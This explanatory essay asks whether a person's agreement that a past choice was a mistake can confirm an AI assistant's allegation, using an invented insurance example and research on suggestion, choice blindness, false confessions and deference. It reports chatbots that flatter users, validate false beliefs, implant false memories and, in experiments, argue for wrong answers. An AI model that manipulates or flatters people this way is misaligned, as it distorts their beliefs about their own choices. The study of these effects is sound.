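# When an AI system's explanation makes people agree that they made a mistake

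## Why people are asked whether their own choice was a mistake

People use AI assistants to go over decisions about money, health and work, including decisions they have already made. An assistant may then make an *allegation*, which is a claim that a particular choice was a mistake by the chooser's own standards because she wanted one thing and picked another. It matters whether the allegation is right, because an assistant that acts on it will give the person what it thinks she wants instead of what she chose. The obvious way to check is to ask her. If she thinks it over and agrees that the allegation is right, her agreement is an *endorsement*. It is unclear how much an endorsement proves, since the assistant's own explanation may have produced it.

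In an invented example, Ruth is choosing between two home insurance plans. One costs $1,500 a year and has a $500 deductible, the part of any claim she pays herself. The other costs $1,200 a year and has a $1,500 deductible. She chooses the low deductible, and an AI assistant tells her that this was a mistake. She has about a one-in-ten chance of a large claim in any year, so the low deductible saves her $1,000 one year in ten, or $100 a year on average, but it costs her an extra $300 a year. The assistant says that Ruth wanted to keep her costs down but chose the low deductible because a big one scared her.

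### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The assistant's arithmetic is fine, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth made a mistake. Insurance nearly always costs more than it pays out on average, and people can have good reason to buy it anyway. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, points out that anyone for whom each further dollar matters less than the one before will pay more than the average value of a loss to insure against it. How much more depends on the person. Three times the average value is a lot, though perhaps not if a sudden $1,000 bill would make Ruth miss a mortgage payment. She may be a cautious person who chose well, or she may be indifferent to risks of this size and have chosen badly, and the purchase alone doesn't show which.

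Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity extends to all behaviour. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what she does. They describe a person with three objects:

- A policy, π, gives the action she takes in every situation.
- A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it.
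- A planner, p, turns wants into actions. All her good sense and all her biases are in it. Given a reward function, it returns a policy.

A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. To learn what she wants, an observer has to find the right pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π completely, including what Ruth would do in situations she has never met. This is far more than any real assistant will know. Watching her for longer cannot help such an observer, who already predicts her perfectly. But for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π, which makes it compatible with Ruth wanting anything at all.

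A planner like that is silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main finding is that their impossibility result, unlike most others of this type, still holds when the observer favours simple explanations over contrived ones. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they construct three absurd pairs to compare with the reasonable ones. Here are all of them, applied to Ruth.

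| Account of Ruth | What she wants | How she gets from wants to actions | Was the low deductible a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, chose well | No sudden large bill | Sensibly | No |
| Indifferent to risk, chose badly | The lowest average cost | With a bias against deductibles | Yes |
| Wants nothing | Nothing; every action scores 0 | Does what she does regardless | No |
| Wants whatever she does | To take exactly the actions she takes | Picks the highest-scoring action each time | No |
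| Wants the reverse of whatever she does | To avoid exactly the actions she takes | Picks the lowest-scoring action each time | Yes, along with everything else she does |

Every row predicts the same behaviour. The argument about simplicity is that any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the program for π. Each absurd pair needs only π and a few short operations, such as "pick the highest score", so its program is close to that minimum length. A reasonable account probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers change what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for chocolate more than for wine, and an account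 of a real person has to include details like that.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reasonable account of someone's behaviour from its opposite. If one reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner minimise the score instead of maximising it, the two changes cancel. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. An account in which Ruth wants big bills and is very bad at getting them is therefore about as simple as the account in which she is cautious.

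The results about the absurd pairs and the mirror images are proven, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one (somebody could rig a language to make any chosen account short). Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable accounts are longer. They argue for this partly from the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour. The practical conclusion does not depend on the conjecture, because the mirror image alone shows that choosing the simplest account cannot identify what Ruth wants.

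People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Nobody could derive these beliefs from observation alone. Suppose the assistant learns that Ruth has $200 in savings. That seems to favour the cautious reading only if the observer already assumes that people with little cash want to avoid surprise bills.

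### What a language model brings to the question

A language model seems like a good source of such assumptions. Its training text is full of people explaining what they wanted, regretting purchases, and telling their friends that they panicked. So it will produce the two explanations a person would consider, rather than the explanation that Ruth wants big bills, and it may well rank those two sensibly by likelihood. This is an improvement on using only a preference for simplicity.

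The same text also contains people's biases, and some evidence suggests that models do not separate these from what people want. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models copy biased human behaviour even where it reveals no relevant preference, and even where the text labels it as a bias. If so, a research article that documents an error could make a model more prone to it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that models reproduce the classic biases from psychology, often in exaggerated form, and that many of these biases have persisted or worsened in later models.

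Another worry is whose standard the model applies. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on how models choose, places their behaviour between human bias and textbook economic rationality. Models discount future rewards more steeply than people do, and their aversion to risk and loss varies by model. An assistant with little aversion to risk might call Ruth's plan a mistake when another would not, even if both know the same things about her.

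These works all concern the choices that models make themselves, rather than their judgments of people's choices. People can spot a bias in others that they have themselves, and perhaps models can too. The works are a reason to check a model's claim that a person made a mistake, but none of them measures how often such claims are right.

### Asking the person

Since the question is about Ruth's own standards, she seems the right judge. The economist Itzhak Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, defined rationality on this basis. Behaviour is rational for a given person if she does not wish to change it when someone confronts her with an analysis of it, and irrational for her if the analysis makes her want to change. The economist Peter Hammond quotes a later version in which the behaviour is also irrational if, after the analysis, she would choose differently in similar circumstances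 in future. This version suits Ruth's decision because she makes it every year.

Gilboa's test counts only regret that comes from the analysis, not from new facts. Someone who loses a reasonable bet will regret it, but that regret does not make the bet irrational. The assistant's message to Ruth mixes new facts with analysis. If she thought the chance of a large claim was one in two and learns that it is one in ten, she may switch plans because she was misinformed, even though her reasoning may have been good. To test whether her choice was a mistake, the assistant would have to establish that she knew the odds, or tell her the odds and see what she wants before it mentions a mistake.

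To tell whether a choice was a mistake under Gilboa's definition, someone has to explain the analysis to the person who made it and find out whether she is uncomfortable with what she did. Choice data cannot show this. Gilboa offers the definition as a guide for decision theorists, whose axioms people regularly violate. If people change their choices once they understand an axiom, it makes sense to keep teaching it. If they keep their choices, the theory has failed as advice, and the theorist should change it. People often do keep them. Of the axiom violations that Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) could clearly interpret in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, roughly 70% were intentional.

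Gilboa accepts an odd consequence of this definition, which is that a person can count as rational because she did not understand the explanation. Suppose two people make the same inconsistent choices, and a decision theorist explains the axiom to both. One understands it and wants to change her answer, so by the definition she was irrational. The other does not understand it and has no wish to change his, so he was rational. Failing to understand can presumably have the opposite effect too. A person who understood nothing may agree because the explanation sounded expert, and since she now wants to change her choice, the definition counts it as irrational for her.

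Gilboa also calls a choice objectively rational if one can convince any reasonable person that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince the chooser that it is wrong. Ruth's plan is probably not objectively rational, as plenty of reasonable people would take the higher deductible. It may still be subjectively rational, but whether anyone can convince her otherwise depends on who is trying. A more persuasive analyst will find more irrationality in the same population, even if what people want stays the same. This is a small problem when the analyst is a lecturer with a well-known theorem, but a larger one when it is an AI system that can produce a fluent, personal case against any choice.

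### Savage and Allais's gambles

Savage is the best-known person to agree that his own choice was a mistake. In May 1952, at a symposium on risk in Paris, he presented the axioms that became the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts that over lunch the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices between gambles.

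One choice was between $500,000 for certain (Gamble 1) and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (Gamble 2). The other was between an 11% chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3) and a 10% chance of $2,500,000 (Gamble 4), with nothing otherwise. Savage picked Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. A certain $500,000 seems too good to risk, and 10% is so close to 11% that the larger prize seems worth the slightly lower chance.

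His theory does not allow both. It requires that a person's choices maximise the average of some measure U of how much she values each outcome. Set the value of winning nothing at zero. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 then means

U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000) + 0.89 × U($500,000),

which simplifies to 0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means exactly the reverse, 0.10 × U($2,500,000) > 0.11 × U($500,000). No values of U satisfy both.

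Savage thought that a person who keeps such preferences after careful deliberation ought to abandon or modify the theory. He described the gambles again, as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, rather than give up the theory himself.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
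| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the draw produces a ticket from 12 to 100, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Savage reasoned from what he called the sure-thing principle that those tickets should therefore make no difference to his choices. On the remaining eleven tickets, both choices are between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his original answer.

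Savage uses an example to explain how a preference can be an error. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realises that he was wrong to be tempted.

That story is persuasive, and it has the same structure as what the assistant tells Ruth, but it is hard to say exactly where the error lies. Dietrich and colleagues looked for it in Savage's reasoning. At lunch he had read the sums and probabilities correctly, made no faulty inference, and not acted against his better judgement. The difference was in how the choice was described. When the options are given as percentages, people tend to compare an 89% chance of nothing with a 90% chance of nothing, and the two look alike. In the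 ticket table, the comparison is between one losing ticket and none. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage sided with the second preference because he approved of the description that produced it, which is unsurprising because his theory consists of tables like that one. The radio example has the same problem. $93.85 feels small beside the price of a car and substantial by itself, and Savage does not say why the second feeling is the accurate one.

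So someone else could accept every step of Savage's argument and still settle on a different preference. She might drop the new preference instead of the old one, or drop the old one and find that it returns when she next sees the percentages. In a small 1974 experiment that Dietrich and colleagues describe, most participants kept their original choices after reading an argument against those choices. This result probably wouldn't have changed Savage's mind, since he gave the sure-thing principle something like the authority of logic, and people can be wrong about logic. His position is coherent, but the assistant can't take it, because its allegation was about Ruth's standards, not everyone's.

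An inconsistency also doesn't show which choice was the mistake. Suppose Ruth has a low deductible on her house and a high one on her car, for risks of about the same size. One of these choices may be a mistake. An assistant designed to save her money will say it was the house policy, but an equally plausible argument could be made that it was the car policy.

### When the analyst is the system under test

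Savage picked the ticket table himself and had a theory to defend, which is already a reason for some suspicion. In Ruth's case, the assistant picks how to describe her choice. It can tell her that she pays $300 a year for protection worth $100. It could just as truthfully tell her that for $25 a month she will never face the extra $1,000 on a claim. She might easily agree that she made a mistake after the first description and deny it after the second. The assistant also words the question that follows, and her answer is then treated as the test of whether the assistant was right.

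*Contamination* is endorsement that comes from the way the assistant made the allegation and would have appeared even if the allegation were false. Ruth's agreement is contaminated if the same explanation would also have persuaded the cautious Ruth, for whom the low deductible was the right plan. In that case her agreement is no evidence for the allegation, though the allegation may still be true. A clear and well-meant explanation of a false allegation could cause contamination, even if the assistant wasn't designed to deceive.

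Armstrong and Mindermann saw part of this problem. They note that people's judgements of their own values shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions, and conclude that an observer cannot simply adopt a person's own view of how rational she is. Their framework also suggests why asking people does not solve the original puzzle. Ruth's answer after an explanation is itself behaviour that can be interpreted in more than one way. She may be reporting her standards accurately, or she may tend to give way to confident explanations. In their own example, a system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it. An assistant that persuades people they made mistakes, and then counts how many agree, would be making the same inference from the same kind of evidence.

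## How being told of a mistake can create the agreement

If Ruth agrees that she made a mistake, the assistant may have shown her something true about herself, or it may have influenced her by *suggestion*, which means leading a person to adopt someone else's account of her own past choice, motive or memory. Psychoanalysts had this problem long before chatbots. When a patient agrees with an analyst's account of what he wanted as a child, the analyst has to work out whether the patient really had that wish or believes he did because the analyst suggested it.

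### Freud and the patient's "yes"

In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) answered a critic who had accused analysts of playing "heads I win, tails you lose". According to the critic, analysts took a patient's agreement as a sign that their interpretation was right, and took his disagreement as resistance, which also showed that it was right. Freud replied that analysts take neither answer at face value. He was writing about what he called constructions, pieces of a patient's forgotten early history that the analyst puts together from dreams, associations and behaviour. A patient may say yes to a construction because he recognises it, but his yes may also be meaningless, or a convenient way to keep the analyst from some other truth.

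Freud thought a patient's no was worth even less than a yes. He wrote that it usually came from resistance, and that the only safe conclusion was that the construction was incomplete. This concedes a lot to the critic, because it means a patient can almost never refute a construction by denying it. An assistant that attributed Ruth's denials to defensiveness would have the same problem.

What Freud trusted was indirect confirmation. A yes has value only if the patient goes on to produce new memories that complete and extend the construction. Freud also counted remarks that the patient did not intend as agreement. He once suggested that a patient who dreamed of the name "Jauner" had meant "Gauner", a swindler. The patient called this far-fetched, but he said "jewagt" instead of "gewagt", making the same swap of letters, and Freud took the slip as a yes. (Speakers of Berlin dialect pronounce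 g as j all the time, so this may be weaker evidence than he supposed.)

In Ruth's case, indirect confirmation might be a detail the assistant could not have given her. For example, she might agree that a big deductible scared her, and add that her neighbour's kitchen flooded the week she bought the policy and that she hardly slept. This seems like better evidence than a simple yes, although the flood is also a decent reason to want a low deductible.

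Freud thought people had "enormously exaggerated" the danger of suggestion. When an analyst offers a wrong construction, he wrote, the patient is untouched by it and says neither yes nor no. He added that he had never misused suggestion in his practice. It is hard to see how he could have known this, because a patient who sincerely accepts a false account of his childhood looks just like one who accepts a true account. The analyst usually has no record of the childhood to compare it with.

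The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made suggestion central to his criticism of Freud. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books* about an essay from October 1980, he quoted his earlier claim that a patient's supposed insight reflects his "conversion to the therapist's interpretation". He also rejected indirect confirmation from the patient's associations. The analyst Judd Marmor had gathered evidence that a therapist's influence contaminates even free associations. If an analyst looks interested whenever a patient mentions his mother, the patient will probably talk about her more, and this new material will then come from the analyst's influence, just as the patient's agreement does.

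Freud had another defence, which Grünbaum named the Tally Argument and attacked in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). On Grünbaum's reading, its premises are that only psychoanalysis gives patients correct insight into the causes of their neuroses and that only correct insight cures them. A lasting cure would then be evidence that the interpretations were true. But patients of rival therapies also get better, and Richardson's *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (1990) describes the classic objection that a patient's recovery can be explained without repression or insight.

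Critics dispute whether Freud relied on cures this heavily, and the 1937 paper supports them, since it is mostly about how patients respond. But the objection does apply to Ruth. If she switches plans and likes the new one, that does not show the old one was a mistake. In nine years out of ten she will have no large claim and an extra $300, which would please her whether or not she is cautious.

An experimenter who knows that an account is false can test Freud's claim that such accounts fail to convince people. Psychologists have since run many experiments of this kind.

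### What people know about their own reasons

A person is more open to suggestion if she has no clear knowledge of her own to check the supplied account against. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack such knowledge about why they do things. In one of their experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described nonexistent differences between the pairs.

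Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person has access to memories and sensations that nobody else has. But they argued that when she explains why she acted, she often gives whatever reason seems plausible, and an observer who knew her history could explain her action about as well.

Edward Rothstein, whose essay had provoked Grünbaum's letter, objected to another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Students watched a film of a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the warm version also liked his accent and mannerisms better, and many insisted that these were why they liked him. Nisbett and Wilson thought the students had cause and effect backwards. Rothstein replied that nobody can act coldly without changing his mannerisms, so the students were probably right. His criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the stockings experiment.

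Ruth knows that she chose the $500 deductible, but she may know much less about how far fear influenced her, and the assistant's allegation supplies that explanation. She would therefore probably accept a false claim about her motive more readily than a false claim about which plan she bought. The effect should be weaker if she worked through the decision explicitly, say by checking her bank account and finding that she couldn't cover more than $500.

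Because people have limited access to their own reasons, any explanation Ruth would have given before the assistant spoke could also have been wrong. She might have said that she was protecting her mortgage payments when in fact she picked the first plan on the page. So if she drops her own explanation for the assistant's, she isn't necessarily replacing a true explanation with a false one.

### Choice blindness

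The stockings experiment shows that a group of people gave wrong reasons, but not which individuals did. Some of them might have chosen the rightmost pair for the reason they gave. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson but no research programme was continuing their work. As a remedy, they offered their own method, choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly replaces the option someone chose with the one she rejected, then asks her why she chose the replacement.

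Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the count included swaps they claimed in a later interview to have noticed. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked little alike. People given unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps, but still a minority.

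People gave reasons for the swapped faces that were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices. Some praised features that only the wrong face had. Others praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding, so their reasons must have come from the original choice. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed something odd but been afraid to say so.

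Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same trick on people rating AI answers. Companies train language models partly on such ratings, in which a person reads two answers and picks the better one. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each twenty pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed participants the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants did not detect 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they fitted.

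| What the justification fitted | Share of the 200 swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected answer, now on screen | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" (only the rejected answer had one) |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Neither in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |
| The person noticed the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |

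One participant rated answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star. He picked the one that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The page then showed him the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. He called it "specific and accurate" because it described Lucifer as the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

His reply is a problem for Freud's test. He accepted a false account of his choice and also gave a specific reason to support it, and about a fifth of the justifications in Wu's study were like his. A supporting detail is therefore weak confirmation if the person could have taken it from the material in front of them. Freud's requirement of new memories is stricter, because a memory brings in information from outside the conversation, but people can invent memories too.

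More encouragingly, in over a third of the swaps, the person accepted the false label but gave reasons that contradicted it and fitted the original choice. A person's reasons can therefore be better evidence of what she preferred than the fact that she didn't object.

Some people also notice and say nothing. In Wu's study, eleven participants caught at least one swap, and another nine never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu thinks it doesn't matter to companies that collect ratings whether someone kept quiet or was fooled, because the label is wrong either way. It does matter when someone is told they made a mistake, because if Ruth says yes just to end the conversation, she will buy the low deductible again next year.

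The effect may be smaller for a choice like Ruth's. Wu's participants probably had weak preferences between two chatbot answers about Lucifer, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and random guessing would have given 50%. When other researchers swapped people's answers on moral questions, participants caught between a third and a half of the swaps. But *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) tested the effect on pension choices, the nearest case to insurance, and found that participants detected at most 37% of the swaps.

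The experiments also differ from Ruth's case because they misstate what the person chose, while the assistant gets her choice right and supplies a reason for it. A false reason is probably harder for her to catch than a false choice, because she has no clear memory to contradict it. This is an inference from Nisbett and Wilson's work, and these experiments don't test it.

A false account of someone's preferences may also become true if they accept it. Wu cites experiments in which people whose preferences for faces had been swapped later chose in line with the swapped preferences, and others in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. If Ruth accepts that she is indifferent to risks of this size, she may start to choose as if she were, and the assistant could mistake this for evidence that its account was right from the start.

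### False confessions

People more easily accept a reason for something they did than a false claim that they did something. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, found that many students would accept even a false claim. Each student typed letters that another student read aloud, after being warned that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. A minute later the computer crashed, and the experimenter accused the typist of pressing the key. None of the typists had pressed it, and they denied it at first.

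The experimenters varied the typing pace and the reader's account of what happened. The reader, who worked for the experimenters, set either a slow pace or a frantic one. After the accusation, she said either that she had seen the typist hit the key or that she had not seen what happened. The experimenter then asked the typist to sign a confession. Outside the room, someone who seemed to be waiting for the next session asked the typist what had gone wrong. The experimenters counted typists as believing the charge if they told this person without qualification that they had hit the key. Finally, the experimenter asked the typist to reconstruct how it had happened.

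| Pace | What the reader said | Signed | Believed it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Had not seen | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast | Had not seen | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow | Saw it happen | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast | Saw it happen | 100% | 65% | 35% |

Each group had fewer than twenty students, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are large. The fast pace left people unsure of what they had done, and the witness gave them a reason to distrust whatever memory they had. Nearly all the invented details came from the group that had both the fast pace and the witness. Ruth would probably be most open to a false allegation if she chose in a hurry or long ago and the assistant cites evidence. A sentence like "your messages that evening show that you were anxious" could have the same effect as the witness, particularly if Ruth can't remember the messages and doesn't look them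 up.

In every group, some students signed a confession they didn't believe. When the pace was slow and there was no witness, about a third of the students signed, and none of them believed the confession. An assistant that recorded only whether Ruth said yes would miss this difference between signing and believing.

Accepting the charge was reasonable, because someone who is unsure what she did ought to take an apparently honest witness seriously. People defer to sources they trust for much the same reason. But a confession obtained this way depends on the witness's word, so it adds no further evidence. If Ruth agrees because the assistant cited her messages, the messages are still the only evidence for the allegation.

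In real interrogations, this process can lead innocent people to believe they committed a crime. *Police-Induced Confessions*, a research review by Kassin and colleagues (2025), describes the case of Peter Reilly, who was 18 when he found his mother beaten to death in 1973. After hours of questioning, police told him that a lie detector test was infallible and that he had failed it. He first said the test was giving him doubts, then that "it really looks like I did it", and later described a vivid memory of cutting her throat. He was convicted, then exonerated soon afterwards.

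In a Nebraska case, four people confessed to a murder after police told them that evidence implicated them and a police psychologist suggested that they had repressed the memory. DNA evidence cleared them twenty years later, but two of them still had vivid memories of the crime. The case seems to contradict Freud's claim that patients are untouched by a wrong construction, which is an analyst's mistaken account of what they have forgotten.

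These extreme cases can't show how often suggestion succeeds, because researchers select them for study after it has succeeded. A chat about a deductible also puts far less pressure on someone than a night in an interrogation room, and Kassin and colleagues note that the false belief often fades. But innocent suspects have strong reasons to resist, while Ruth has little to lose by agreeing that she overpaid for insurance.

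### Chatbots and false memories

A language model can plant a false detail in someone's memory without a police interrogation or an accomplice. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime. Three groups then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading. A misleading question might mention the robbers' car when the robbers had come on foot. One group answered in a survey, another talked to a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third talked to a chatbot that ran on a language model. A control group got no misleading questions.

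People who talked to the language model formed over three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as those who took the survey. They still had just as many a week later. The survey is the more useful comparison because both groups were given the same false details. The conversation itself seems to have led to more false memories, perhaps because a chatbot can affirm a wrong answer and build on it.

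Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, found a similar difference among 180 people who read an article. Some then read a summary containing false details, while others discussed the article with a chatbot that slipped false details into the conversation. Both groups formed false memories, but the chatbot group formed significantly more. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the false details also made people less confident about what they remembered correctly. This loss of confidence is a mild form of the memory distrust seen in the confession cases.

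The MIT Media Lab, where the two studies originated, calls the capacity of AI systems to distort memory "unprecedented". That seems too strong given what happened in Nebraska. But the studies do suggest that Ruth is more likely to accept a false allegation if an assistant talks it through with her than if it only states it in a sentence.

Whether this applies to Ruth depends on which part of the allegation is false. Participants in the 2025 study were recalling an article that had no personal relevance to them, shortly after reading it, and had no other source to consult. Ruth can look up her deductible, but the assistant also says she wanted to keep her costs down, which is partly a claim about what she was thinking when she bought the policy. If she remembers that afternoon only vaguely, a few friendly messages that assume she had this motive could lead her to remember having it. The chatbots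 in these experiments were designed to mislead, but an honestly mistaken assistant could say the same things.

### When the outcome is already known

An assistant can also get agreement without saying anything false, by mentioning how things turned out. Suppose it brings up Ruth's choice after three years without a claim. She has paid an extra $900 and got nothing back, so her choice looks like a mistake.

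Two biases contribute to this agreement, and psychologists study them separately. The first, hindsight bias, makes a past event seem more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 with accounts of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who learned how the war ended rated that ending as more likely, given the earlier events, than people who did not know. They did so even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known.

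In another study that year, Fischhoff and Beyth had people estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When people later tried to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher chances than they actually gave to events they believed had happened. Similarly, Ruth may now remember thinking that a claim was very unlikely, even if it worried her at the time.

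Outcome bias makes people judge a decision as worse because it ended badly, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with medical decisions and gambles. Participants rated the thinking behind the same decision as better when the result was good. They also rated the choice of a gamble lower when the option not chosen would have paid off, which is close to Ruth's position. The participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway. Baron and Hershey suggested that a bad outcome brings to mind the arguments against a choice, and an assistant that explains a mistake also lists such arguments.

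Ruth has a one-in-ten chance of a large claim each year, so the chance of three years without one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That chance is the same whether she is cautious and chose well or indifferent and chose badly. Three years without a large claim are therefore not evidence that she made a mistake, but they make her more likely to agree with the allegation in either case. If a pipe had burst in the first year, the low deductible would have saved her $1,000 for an extra $300, and she would probably have rejected the allegation even if it was true.

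These effects should be weakest when Ruth has not yet learned the outcome, or when she clearly remembers what she thought the odds were. Their strength is less certain when people judge their own choices, because Baron and Hershey's participants rated other people's decisions, and someone rating her own may be inclined to defend it.

An outcome can still teach Ruth something about the odds. If she once thought the yearly chance of a large claim was one in two, three claim-free years should change her mind, since they are nearly six times as likely if the chance is one in ten. But any regret she then feels comes from new facts, so it would not count under Gilboa's test.

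## Why people defer to a language model, and whether warnings help

Ruth may also agree that she made a mistake without misremembering anything, simply because that was the assistant's answer. *Deference to the model* means adopting a view because it is the model's. It is the reverse of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give users the answers they want to hear, because in sycophancy the user's view shapes the model's answer.

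Deference is often sensible. Ruth probably doesn't know how often pipes burst in houses like hers, and the assistant might. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) contrasts deferring to an adviser with weighing the adviser's reasons. Someone who believes a physicist about exotic states of matter is deferring, because she can't check the claim herself. But if a friend talks her out of buying a flashy mountain bike by reminding her that she only wants to ride five flat miles to work, she is weighing a reason. She can see that point for herself, even if she doesn't trust the friend.

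Ruth can reasonably defer to the assistant about the odds of a claim. If she also defers about what she wants, her agreement only repeats the assistant's opinion, so nobody can use it to check that opinion.

### How sycophancy and deference combine

A sycophantic assistant may well miss more of Ruth's mistakes than it invents, since it tends to affirm what she did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In an experiment reported in an earlier version (2025), people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. A single conversation with a sycophantic model left people less willing to take responsibility and make amends.

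But people don't always want to hear that they were right. Suppose Ruth writes, "I keep wondering if I wasted my money on this plan." An assistant that follows her hints will probably agree that she did. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs, and the belief that one has made a mistake can be false too. The assistant's reply repeats Ruth's own doubt, but it looks like a second opinion from something that knows about insurance. If she defers to it, she will conclude that she wasted her money without having learned anything.

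Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still make them confident of something false. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, neither factual guardrails on the chatbot nor warnings to the user removed the effect. This is possible because a chatbot can mislead someone just by choosing which true things to mention. Simulations can't show how often this happens to real people, though.

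Sycophancy can also make users more willing to accept an allegation they did not hint at. If the assistant has spent ten minutes telling Ruth how sensible her questions are, she may be readier to believe it when it says her choice was a mistake. She may not notice the flattery either. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a preprint by Rathje and colleagues, who concluded that people prefer sycophantic AI and are blind to its sycophancy.

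### Advisers that are always wrong

If people could learn which models to trust, deference would do less harm. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether they can. Participants answered 30 questions on science, probability and logic, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. The questions were hard enough that participants in the first two experiments got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing.

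Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a language model acting as an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. On the fifth question, every adviser disagreed with the participant. If participants had learned anything from the adviser's record, they should have switched their answers less often when the adviser had been wrong before.

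In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. They were unsure about the fifth question, so about 40% would have switched by chance. The share who switched was 95% with a helpful adviser, 80% with a mixed one, and 61% with an unhelpful one. The students followed the unhelpful adviser less often, but most still followed it after seeing it get all four previous questions wrong.

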